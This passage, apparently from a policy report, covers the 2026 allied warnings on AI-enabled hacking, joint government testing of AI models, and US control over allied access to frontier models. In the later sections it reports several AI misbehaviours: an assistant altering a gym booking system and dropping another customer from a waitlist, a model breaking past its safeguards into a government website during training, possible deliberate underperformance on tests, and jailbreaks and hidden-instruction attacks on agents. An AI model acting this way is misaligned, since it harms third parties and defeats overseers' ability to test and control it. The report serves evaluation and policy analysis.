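On 11 June the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review that treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

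They were less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing also included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as thorough a search. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The Australian Signals Directorate noted, however, that a single release of Mozilla's Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found.

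The June warning depended mainly on exploits arriving sooner after someone discovers a flaw. That is also where the evidence is strongest.

### Why agreement was easier here

All five countries run much the same software, so a hospital in Wellington and a bank in Toronto can have the same security flaw. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Mythos found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. By contrast, only some allies received Russian gas.

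The agencies also didn't have to judge intent, which is the hardest part of a threat assessment. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reported that in April the NCSC was already handling four nationally significant incidents a week and traced most of them to hostile governments. Hostile hackers clearly existed, and the open question was how much AI would help them. Laboratories can partly answer that question because an exploit either works or doesn't.

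Intelligence sharing is a less convincing explanation. Five of the six agencies belong to services that have exchanged secrets for decades, which probably helps them agree on a text quickly. But Singapore, which is not in the Five Eyes, reached a similar conclusion two months earlier. Its Cyber Security Agency warned in *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) that frontier models could reportedly cut the time needed to find flaws and build exploits from months to hours. The word "reportedly" suggests that Singapore was relying on what others had published, so governments could apparently recognise this danger from public information.

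The advice also put little strain on relations between the allies. Unlike in the disputes over Soviet gas and Huawei, no country had to stop buying from or selling to anyone. Replacing old equipment is expensive, and some machines must stop while technicians update them, but each country's own companies and public bodies would pay for this.

Countries could also follow the advice without the best models, so the American order restricting Mythos and Fable didn't stop them. Australia's government told its agencies they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models" to stay protected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

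One statement cannot show which of these conditions mattered most. The omissions must have helped too, since a paragraph on Chinese models, or on who should have access to American ones, would have required clearance from trade and foreign ministries. The six agencies do not all sign every joint text, even when signing requires little of them. For example, the United States was not a partner in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on opportunities for artificial intelligence in cyber defence*, though Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand were.

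### Was the warning alarmist?

Security specialists disagreed about the statement in interviews with ClearanceJobs, a news site for Americans who do classified work. Steven Swift of the security company Suzu Labs called it "fear-mongering". He argued that hackers already break into governments and businesses with ordinary tools, and that an AI agent merely runs the same attack in a different way. He added that AI agents could already do this, so the ability was not months away. John Strand, who had spent 15 years in the Five Eyes intelligence community, thought officials were "horribly behind" in understanding how quickly AI can carry out an attack.

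The agencies largely shared Swift's point about old methods, which weakens it as an objection. The Australians had written in April that AI speeds up attacks without introducing new tactics. Swift also recommended the same remedies, including prompt updates, and acknowledged that it would be a win if talk of AI finally persuaded organisations to adopt them.

Reuters observed that the agencies had mostly restated core advice. They had anticipated this complaint, writing that their recommendations "are not new, but are now urgent". An invented example shows why that can be true. A hospital installs all available updates every P days, and attackers need E days after an update appears to build an exploit. If updates appear at random times and E is smaller than P, then for each flaw

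average time exposed to attack = (P − E)² / 2P

| Hospital updates every | Attackers need | Average exposure per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10 days | 0.6 days |
| 14 days | 1 day | 6.0 days |
| 3 days | 1 day | 0.7 days |

When attackers speed up from ten days to one, a hospital that changes nothing is exposed for about ten times as long. Updating every three days would bring its exposure back to roughly the original level. The formula does not cover zero-days, which are flaws that have no update yet. The hospital has to rely on measures such as disconnecting systems and rehearsing its response to deal with those.

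The agencies have a weaker answer to the complaint about missing detail. They could have cited AISI's published results in a sentence and stated how confident they were, as the NCSC did in 2025. Without that, outsiders cannot tell how far the signatories' views had moved. According to *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (Manthorpe, 2026), Horne called models such as Mythos "warning shots" in April but did not consider AI a national security threat at the time, because the models were exposing more weaknesses without finding new kinds of attack. In June he signed a call for urgent action, but he may not have changed his mind, since the call describes AI-assisted attacks mainly as a business risk.

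Kristen Santora of the technology company Invi Grid made a different criticism, telling ClearanceJobs that organisations should worry less about attackers with AI and more about the AI systems they already run. The agencies had devoted a document to that subject in May, but the June statement did not mention it.

### What has happened since June

If the agencies meant that powerful models would soon be widely available, they were right, though some were already available. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5, and Axios reported in June that a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, ranked alongside it on one general leaderboard and cost about a fifth as much to run. In July the Australian Signals Directorate advised that organisations could find and fix flaws by coordinating widely available AI tools well, and that attackers could misuse the same methods.

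Attackers have become faster. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's threat researchers described a criminal who used AI agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. The agents scanned for weaknesses and solved problems without manual help. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* mentions a campaign that Google disrupted, in which attackers used a zero-day exploit developed with AI. But both attacks may have come before the June warning. The theft comes close to contradicting the NCSC's 2025 forecast about automation, but that forecast concerned advanced attacks with no skilled person involved. In this case, a criminal had broken into a company's cloud systems and written the agents' instructions.

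Figures on the number of attacks are harder to interpret. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* reported that in October the Australian Signals Directorate called AI the "defining force" in cyber threats over the past year. The agency had issued more than 4,400 warnings about possible malicious activity, 80 per cent more than in the previous 12 months, but an agency will also issue more warnings if it searches harder. Britain's count of serious incidents may be a better measure, because it had held fairly steady from October 2025 to April 2026. A lasting rise well above four a week would support the June forecast.

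Countries also use much of the same software. The same month, someone using an OpenAI model found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Several governments temporarily took sites offline to protect them, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este aici. Nu putem da timpul înapoi*.

Some of the clearest developments concern dangers that the June statement omitted. On 5 August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told organisations to consider foreign ownership, control and influence when they rely on an AI provider. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reported that days later the directorate pointed to its May guidance after an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to get its user into a class and removed another customer from the waiting list.

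A more serious case had already happened in June, the month of the joint warning. During training, an OpenAI model got around its safeguards and broke into an Australian government website. Digi24 reported that OpenAI discovered the breach only in August and told the Australian authorities in September. By late October, the Australian Signals Directorate was listing unintended actions by AI agents among the new threats.

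## Can joint testing give allies the same facts?

In June 2026, the Five Eyes agencies warned about AI and hacking, relying partly on evidence from one British laboratory. An ally that doesn't want to rely only on another government's results can test a model itself or with others. Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union have run three joint testing exercises since 2024. In the first, three institutes gave one model the same school maths problems and got scores more than 5 percentage points apart.

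### How a government tests a model

Testers often begin with a scenario, such as a criminal with little training using a model to break into a hospital's network. They decide which ability the criminal would need from the model, such as exploiting a known flaw without help, and look for tasks that measure it. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises writing down the purpose of a test and the exact ability before running anything. But network members and companies left open whether testers should start from a "risk model", a theory of how what they measure could lead to real harm, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

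American and British testers used three kinds of task when they examined OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. They asked the model questions with known answers, gave it software tools and a job to finish in a virtual environment, and had scientific experts probe it as it worked. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, describes the tests in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

Testers learn little from a task once every strong model can complete it. If the answers are on the internet, a model may have memorised them during training. Testers can prevent this by keeping their tasks secret, but then an ally that cannot see the tasks has to trust whoever wrote them.

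Before the real test, testers usually try to get the model to perform well by rewording instructions, letting it reason for longer or giving it better tools. They call this elicitation. A model that fails because of a confusing instruction may still be dangerous if someone words the instruction better. But testers who keep adjusting until the score rises can fit their method to those tasks. The guide therefore suggests experimenting on two to five tasks, tuning on 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks, and keeping the remaining 20 to 30 per cent unseen for the final score.

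Two competent institutes can still get different results from one model, because they may differ in:

- the wording of the instructions, and whether they include worked examples
- the tools the model can use and the amount of text it may produce before the test stops
- the company that hosts the model, since some run compressed versions with less ability
- the language of the task
- whether the developer's safeguards are switched on
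- the number of attempts, and how the testers combine them
- the grader, which may be a program, a person or another AI model

The number of attempts a model is allowed can greatly change a test's result. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 20 per cent of attempts. An institute that reports the average will report 20 per cent. An institute that allows ten independent attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them works has about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of recording it as solved. The first figure is more useful to a company that needs a reliable assistant, and the second to a government worried about hackers who can keep trying. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reported that a real model solved 45 of 79 hacking tasks on some of its ten attempts and failed them on others.

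Afterwards, testers read the records of what the model did. They look for broken tools, shortcuts such as finding the answer online, and signs that the model recognised the test. Someone then has to decide what the score means for the hospital, but the institutes left how to interpret results out of their guide.

### Ten institutes and a change of name

The institutes launched their network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, building on the ambition leaders had recorded in Seoul six months earlier. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) listed founders from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The membership has not changed since. Kenya and Singapore are partners rather than allies. Of NATO's 32 members, only Britain, Canada, France and the United States have their own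 seats. Another 22 are represented through the EU, and six, including Norway and Turkey, have no seat at all.

A day earlier, in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), members had set out six qualities that a risk assessment should have:

- Actionable: it informs specific precautions, for example by comparing the risk with a level of tolerance that the assessors defined in advance.
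- Transparent: the assessors publish as much of their method and results as privacy, safety and commercial secrecy allow.
- Comprehensive: it covers a broad range of real harms, including the effects of wide use.
- Multistakeholder: companies, academics and civil society contribute as well as governments.
- Iterative: the assessors repeat it regularly, before and after a model's release.
- Reproducible: outsiders can repeat the work and check it.

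In the statement, members wrote that they might conduct joint risk assessments, but they kept their "flexibility" over their own assessments and over how to weigh risks against benefits. They thus promised a shared scientific basis while leaving each government to decide how much risk to tolerate.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped the word "safety" from the network's title, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Governments can agree on how to run a test for very different reasons. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, presented the network's mission as building trust in AI. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes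 Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will continue to advocate for US interests.

The network completed its guide when it met again in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members had also published separate papers on questions they had left open. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. France's institute advised testers with little money to first work out which results would change a decision.

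The guide covers a narrow area, mainly automated tests of ability that use existing tasks. It leaves out the kinds of test that bear most directly on misuse and loss of control: attempts to break safeguards, experiments on whether AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't, and tests of how a model tends to behave when it has a choice. It also leaves most questions about AI agents to other documents, though the members plan to work on agents next.

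### What the joint exercises found

| Exercise | Who took part | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain and Singapore ran the tests | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading, knowledge in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Network members, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages, hacking |
| July 2025 | Nine members, without the United States | Several, not named | Fraud, data leaks and hacking by AI agents |

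The first exercise was a trial run, and the organisers knew that the maths and reading tests were probably too easy. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each showed the model eight worked examples before the maths problems. Singapore reported a score of 89.9 per cent and the Americans reported 96.4, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The institutes then shared their code, read the model's answers together, and found that they had extracted the final answers differently and set different limits on the length of the model's text. After they removed those differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent, and Britain's was 94.8.

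On the reading test, the three countries' scores differed because they ran the test differently. The model had to answer questions about a passage and recognise when the passage did not contain the answer. The American institute scored it at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. The Americans spent extra time improving their instructions and told the model to reason step by step, while the other two used basic instructions. The American figure is probably more useful to a government that wants to know what a determined attacker could get out of the model, though the British figure may be closer to what a casual user would see.

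Weeks later, the American and British institutes published results for o1 that appeared to contradict each other. They had tested it before its release, as they had already done with an Anthropic model, according to NIST. The Americans found that o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35 per cent for the best older model. The British used 47 challenges, most of them private, and found that o1 solved 36 per cent of those at the level they called "cybersecurity apprentice", compared with 46 per cent for the best older model.

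o1 scored 10 points higher than its rivals in one country's test and 10 points lower in the other's. The tests used different tasks, and few of them. On the American test, 10 points is four challenges out of 40. If those challenges are treated as a random sample, a score of 45 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Both governments' institutes had also worked around faults in how this version of o1 used tools. Despite their different results, they jointly concluded that o1 performed largely on a par with the older models, except for some extra ability in cryptography.

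NIST published the American findings on biology, but the British institute did not publish its own. The public therefore could not compare the two sets of findings in one of the areas where an error would be most serious.

For the second exercise, members produced 6,000 new prompts by translating questions about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. An AI model graded the answers, and its results looked fairly similar across languages. But people who spoke the languages found mistakes in the grading, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). An ally that relied on the automatic scores could have misjudged how well the safeguards worked for its own citizens. Having learned from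 their first attempt, the members also agreed on the instructions for the hacking tests beforehand, which saved time later.

The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) announced the third and largest exercise on 17 July 2025, when the network was meeting in Vancouver. The listed participants did not include the United States, although the hacking tests used software from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

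In one half of the exercise, two AI agents each received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity. Others were harmless requests that contained a trap, for instance a file with hidden instructions to send the user's data to a stranger. The better agent behaved safely in about 46 per cent of cases on average and the weaker one in about 23 per cent.

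Seah and colleagues compared human graders with two AI judges. The AI judges' grades differed from the humans' in roughly 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and were usually more lenient. For example, the human graders recognised a task that involved moving money out of stolen accounts as malicious, but the AI judges did not. The humans also disagreed among themselves about whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some marked doubtful cases as impossible to grade, while others insisted on a pass or a fail.

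Canada's team found that, in some tests with hidden malicious instructions, agents appeared safer in Farsi than in English. The team suspected that the agents were worse at following the malicious instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. One government could read this result as a sign of good safeguards, while another could read it as a warning.

In the other half, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran hacking tests on two openly available models. They varied the instructions, the tools and the amount of text the models could produce, and most of these changes made little difference. The results depended most on which collection of tasks was used. The first exercise showed that small differences in method can have a large effect, but apparently this isn't true for every model and every test.

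Technical faults, rather than the models, caused some of the failures. A search for error messages found signs of such faults in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts on the easier set of tasks, and in 13 per cent of the other's. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The write-up also contains a mistake. Its statistical analysis found that Model E got worse when the testers increased the randomness of its answers, but its key findings list Model F instead. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter summary, repeats the mistake. An official who read only the summary would probably draw the wrong conclusion about both models.

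These mistakes strengthen the case for joint testing, because institutes that work separately can catch each other's errors. Singapore's low maths score stood out only because two other teams had run the same test. The network's aim of making tests more alike could weaken this check. If every institute uses the same software, tasks and AI judge, their results will agree more often, but they will also share any hidden fault. Allies need to run some tests identically, so that they can compare results, and design others separately.

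### Two attempts at a common evidence base

Ministers need more than tests of individual models. The *International AI Safety Report* reviews wider research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work. About 100 experts wrote the 2025 edition, including representatives nominated by 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the second edition, published on 3 February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominated members of its advisory panel, PR Newswire (2026) reported. A government that nominates an expert commits to much less than one that signs a declaration, because it need not accept what the expert helps to write.

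The UN General Assembly set up a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. The panel (2026) published its preliminary report in July 2026, shortly before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. Its 40 members include scientists from 12 NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia, as well as China, Russia and Iran. The United Nations stressed that they serve in a personal capacity, so their membership is not evidence of what their governments believe.

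The panel's mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreement without recommending particular policies. Its members affirmed "broad" agreement with the findings but did not have to endorse every point. This allows scientists from rival countries to publish together, but a minister cannot tell from an affirmation of broad agreement whether the panel was nearly unanimous or badly split about a particular danger.

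The panel of scientists was franker than the diplomats. It wrote that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It described misuse by novices, the lack of reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and most countries' dependence on systems they cannot build or inspect. None of the six summit texts from Bletchley to Ankara covers all three. The scientists could probably be franker because they were not committing any government to act.

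The two reports should not count as independent confirmations of the same danger. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel cites the *International AI Safety Report* for several claims. One is that assurance about safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, because government experts mostly see the test data that companies choose to share.

The panel also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), working with mostly Chinese contributors, reached a similar result in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference. Most of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation. They too called for tests that produce comparable evidence. So the wish for common measurements extends well beyond America's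 allies. It is poor evidence that governments see a common threat, because Chinese and American experts could agree on how to score a hacking test even while their governments saw each other as the likely attackers.

In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026), the head of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, proposed linking the institutes' work with the UN panel. This could help countries without testers of their own. It would work best for general methods, since the institutes are unlikely to share details of their tests on weapons or hacking with a body whose members come from rival states.

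### What a score leaves open

A joint test can tell allies what a model did under certain conditions. It cannot tell them whether anyone intends to use the model against them, how well their own networks would hold up, or how much risk they should accept. In this invented example, two allies accept the same test result, that a model completes 60 per cent of attacks on an undefended network:

| | First ally | Second ally |
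|---|---|---|
| Chance that a hostile group tries this year | 50% | 10% |
| Chance that the attack works without defences | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that the defences fail to stop it | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of a successful attack | 6% | 0.6% |

The first ally faces ten times as much risk as the second. If both governments tolerate a risk of up to 1 per cent, only the first will act. If a better test raised the shared figure from 60 to 70 per cent, the two risks would rise from 6 and 0.6 per cent to 7 and 0.7 per cent, and neither government would change its decision. Past a certain point, allies would gain more from comparing their estimates of intent and their defences than from testing the model again.

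The test matters much more when the models' success rate is close to zero. If no model can carry out the attack, both allies can ignore this danger, whatever they think of the hackers. Once a model succeeds, both have to take their other estimates seriously. AISI's results for Mythos carried so much weight because it was the first model to take over AISI's simulated company network. A common test is most useful for warning of new abilities, provided that earlier testers had tried hard enough to find them.

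Institutes that jointly test a model for loss of control could all record good behaviour and still be wrong about what it would do elsewhere. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that a model that recognises a test could deliberately score lower on dangerous abilities. In a mild example from the third exercise, an agent asked to create a fake identity did so, but described the task as a simulation and advised acting ethically in real life. Testers can search a model's written reasoning for such remarks, but according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a model that does not mention the test may still have recognised it.

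The allies' joint tests so far have also used relatively accessible models. The first two exercises and the hacking tests in the third used models that anyone could download. To compare results on the most capable models, the institutes need access to them before or soon after release, and even AISI has not had that access for some of them.

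## What happens when one ally controls access to the models?

American companies make most of the models that allied institutes want to test, so what those institutes can examine depends on decisions by the companies and the US government. Britain's AISI had more access than most other allies. Between April and October 2026, it received Claude Mythos before almost anyone else, missed a later version, and then reportedly regained early access.

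### From selected partners to a shutdown

At first Anthropic chose who could use Mythos. In April it gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

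On 2 June Anthropic offered access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic looked for partners whose software many others rely on. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This was a sensible way to protect the most users, but it favoured widely used software over countries that hostile hackers were especially likely to attack. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 of the countries. The list includes no NATO member that has a land border with Russia, though it may be incomplete.

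The same day, President Trump signed an executive order under which developers could voluntarily let the US government test new models up to 30 days before public release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and was for general use, while only Glasswing partners could use Mythos. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using them. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

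### What worried Washington

According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave some. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the US government published no evidence against it.

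Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the Trump administration was also concerned that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries might misuse such models. A ban on foreign nationals is a crude answer to that concern. It treated a British government tester like a Russian intelligence officer, and if Anthropic had been able to sort its customers by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the reported bypass.

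The order may have an innocent explanation. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, one peer argued that the US government had found security flaws and used the legislation available to it, with no hidden agenda (transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Export controls restrict what foreigners can get, so officials could have cut off allies without deciding that those allies were dangerous. But American export rules often give close allies easier terms than rivals, and this order did not.

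Washington relaxed the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more requests that were harmless.

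Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls in return for Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also promised American agencies earlier access, staff to work alongside their testers and quick warnings about new jailbreaks. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but when the controls ended, Anthropic was still discussing with the US government which foreign Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

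### What became of the "trusted partners"

The G7 summit in Évian began three days after the order. Leaders discussed a scheme that would let "trusted partners" outside the United States use advanced American models. The partners could be countries or companies, and the scheme might have offered a way around the restrictions, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

Europeans mostly appealed to American interests. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued that because Europe's and America's financial systems were connected, it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to use the best models safely. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, wanted the technology to be available to all countries but said Europe had to catch up. Diplomats told The National that trusted partners could help keep China from catching up with the United States and Europe by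 exchanging innovations.

On 26 June, within ten days of the summit, OpenAI used the phrase differently. It announced that, at the White House's request, it would first offer GPT-5.6 to "a small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with the government. Combs (2026) reported in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* that the company did not want the arrangement to become long-term. The Next Web, citing Politico, described the group as approved American firms.

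In July CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies and organisations could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. In ChinaTechNews.com's repost of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denies that the administration approves private companies' releases. The two accounts don't quite contradict each other, because a government can influence who gets early access without formally approving a launch. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, described the change as a shift of power from the technology companies to the government.

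The American list thus seems to have been named after the allies' proposal. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the "trusted partner" programme as one of the most sought-after things in corporate America. Foreign bodies continued to negotiate access separately. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 by then.

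Asked whether the restrictions contradicted Pax Silica, the US-led grouping on AI supply chains, a State Department representative told The National that promoting American technology and protecting it were compatible. But the restrictions had done enough damage that Senator Jeanne Shaheen attended NATO's Ankara summit partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access.

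### Britain loses its early look

Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before the model launched on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a major model had been withheld from the institute, and that comparable American organisations had received it. Some British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

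In a letter to a parliamentary committee, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He also stressed that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story ran in Business Standard.

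| Models | Launch | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Published test results six days later |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 9 June | Tested both before launch |
| GPT-6 Astra | Around the start of September | Tested before launch |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | None before launch |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | White House asked the companies to wait for US tests |

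A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and that it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). AISI's early look at GPT-6 Astra is compatible with that policy only if the Americans had already finished their own tests.

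The argument for securing systems first has some merit. In one government test, Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours, according to The Next Web. If a new model can do that, Washington has good reason to limit who knows about the flaws until it has fixed them. But Britain uses much of the same software, and while its testers wait for Washington to secure American systems, they cannot use the model to look for flaws in British ones.

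The request could also leave AISI no time to test a model before launch. If American agencies take their full 30 days and the company releases the model as soon as they finish, AISI first sees it on the same day as the public. AISI can still test the model afterwards, but criminals may already be using it by the time AISI issues a warning.

The White House then changed course. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share unreleased models with AISI, and it credited the change to private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

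Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, concluded from the dispute that Washington increasingly treated its lead in AI as a security asset, and that any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years was "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, drew a very different lesson. He called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" because AISI had more capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI. Funding figures support his claim about capacity. The British government has backed AISI with £360 million (about $480 million), while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million this year. Denying AISI access therefore risks leaving Americans less well informed too.

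### Judging a danger second-hand

A government that can't examine a model has to decide how much to believe those who can. CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies Europe, observed that governments don't want to depend on companies' claims or on classified American assessments.

In this invented example, a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model could break into its hospitals' networks. It might hear about the model from any of these sources:

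- Its own testers would report the ability 90 per cent of the time if it exists, and 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't.
- A foreign official who has to justify an export ban would raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time if the ability exists, but also 45 per cent of the time if it doesn't.
- A company that wants to sell the model would call it harmless 95 per cent of the time if it is, but also 50 per cent of the time if it isn't.

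Bayes' rule gives these new estimates:

| What the government hears | Its new estimate of the danger |
|---|---|
| Its own testers find the ability | 69% |
| Its own testers don't find it | 3% |
| The foreign official raises the alarm | 33% |
| The company calls the model harmless | 12% |
| The official raises the alarm and the company calls it harmless | 21% |

If the government has its own testers, it ends up either fairly worried or hardly worried at all. Without them, it hears a warning and a reassurance that almost cancel out, so its level of worry barely changes. The last row assumes that the official and the company form their views independently. Both may be telling the truth, but an outsider cannot easily tell.

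Most allied governments were in roughly this position in June. Washington treated Fable 5 as a security risk, while Anthropic called the reported bypass minor. Britain was better informed because AISI had tested the model. In the Lords debate, a peer claimed that AISI had found ways round the safeguards before the launch, including some that might reveal how to make dangerous substances. The minister confirmed that AISI had run tests but did not confirm the claim. She declined to discuss American decisions when asked whether Washington would lift its controls if Anthropic fixed the problem. Even an ally with its own evidence may be reluctant to publicly contradict a country that protects it.

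Access had been more useful in April. According to the law firm Wiggin, British ministers wrote to business leaders that month about AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. With that finding, they could warn British companies without repeating Anthropic's marketing or an American estimate.

The United States could make its conclusions easier to trust by explaining how it reaches them. An ally that receives only the conclusions cannot check whether the reviewers looked for the dangers it cares about. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September the United States had still not published its framework for reviewing frontier models, and that groups from the American left and right jointly asked for its release.

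Unequal access may also distort what allies find. The American review covers only closed models, which their developers tightly control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). Any institute can download an open model, including many Chinese ones, and test it for as long as it likes. Allied testers could therefore find more faults in open models partly because they have tested those models more thoroughly.

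### The protector as a source of danger

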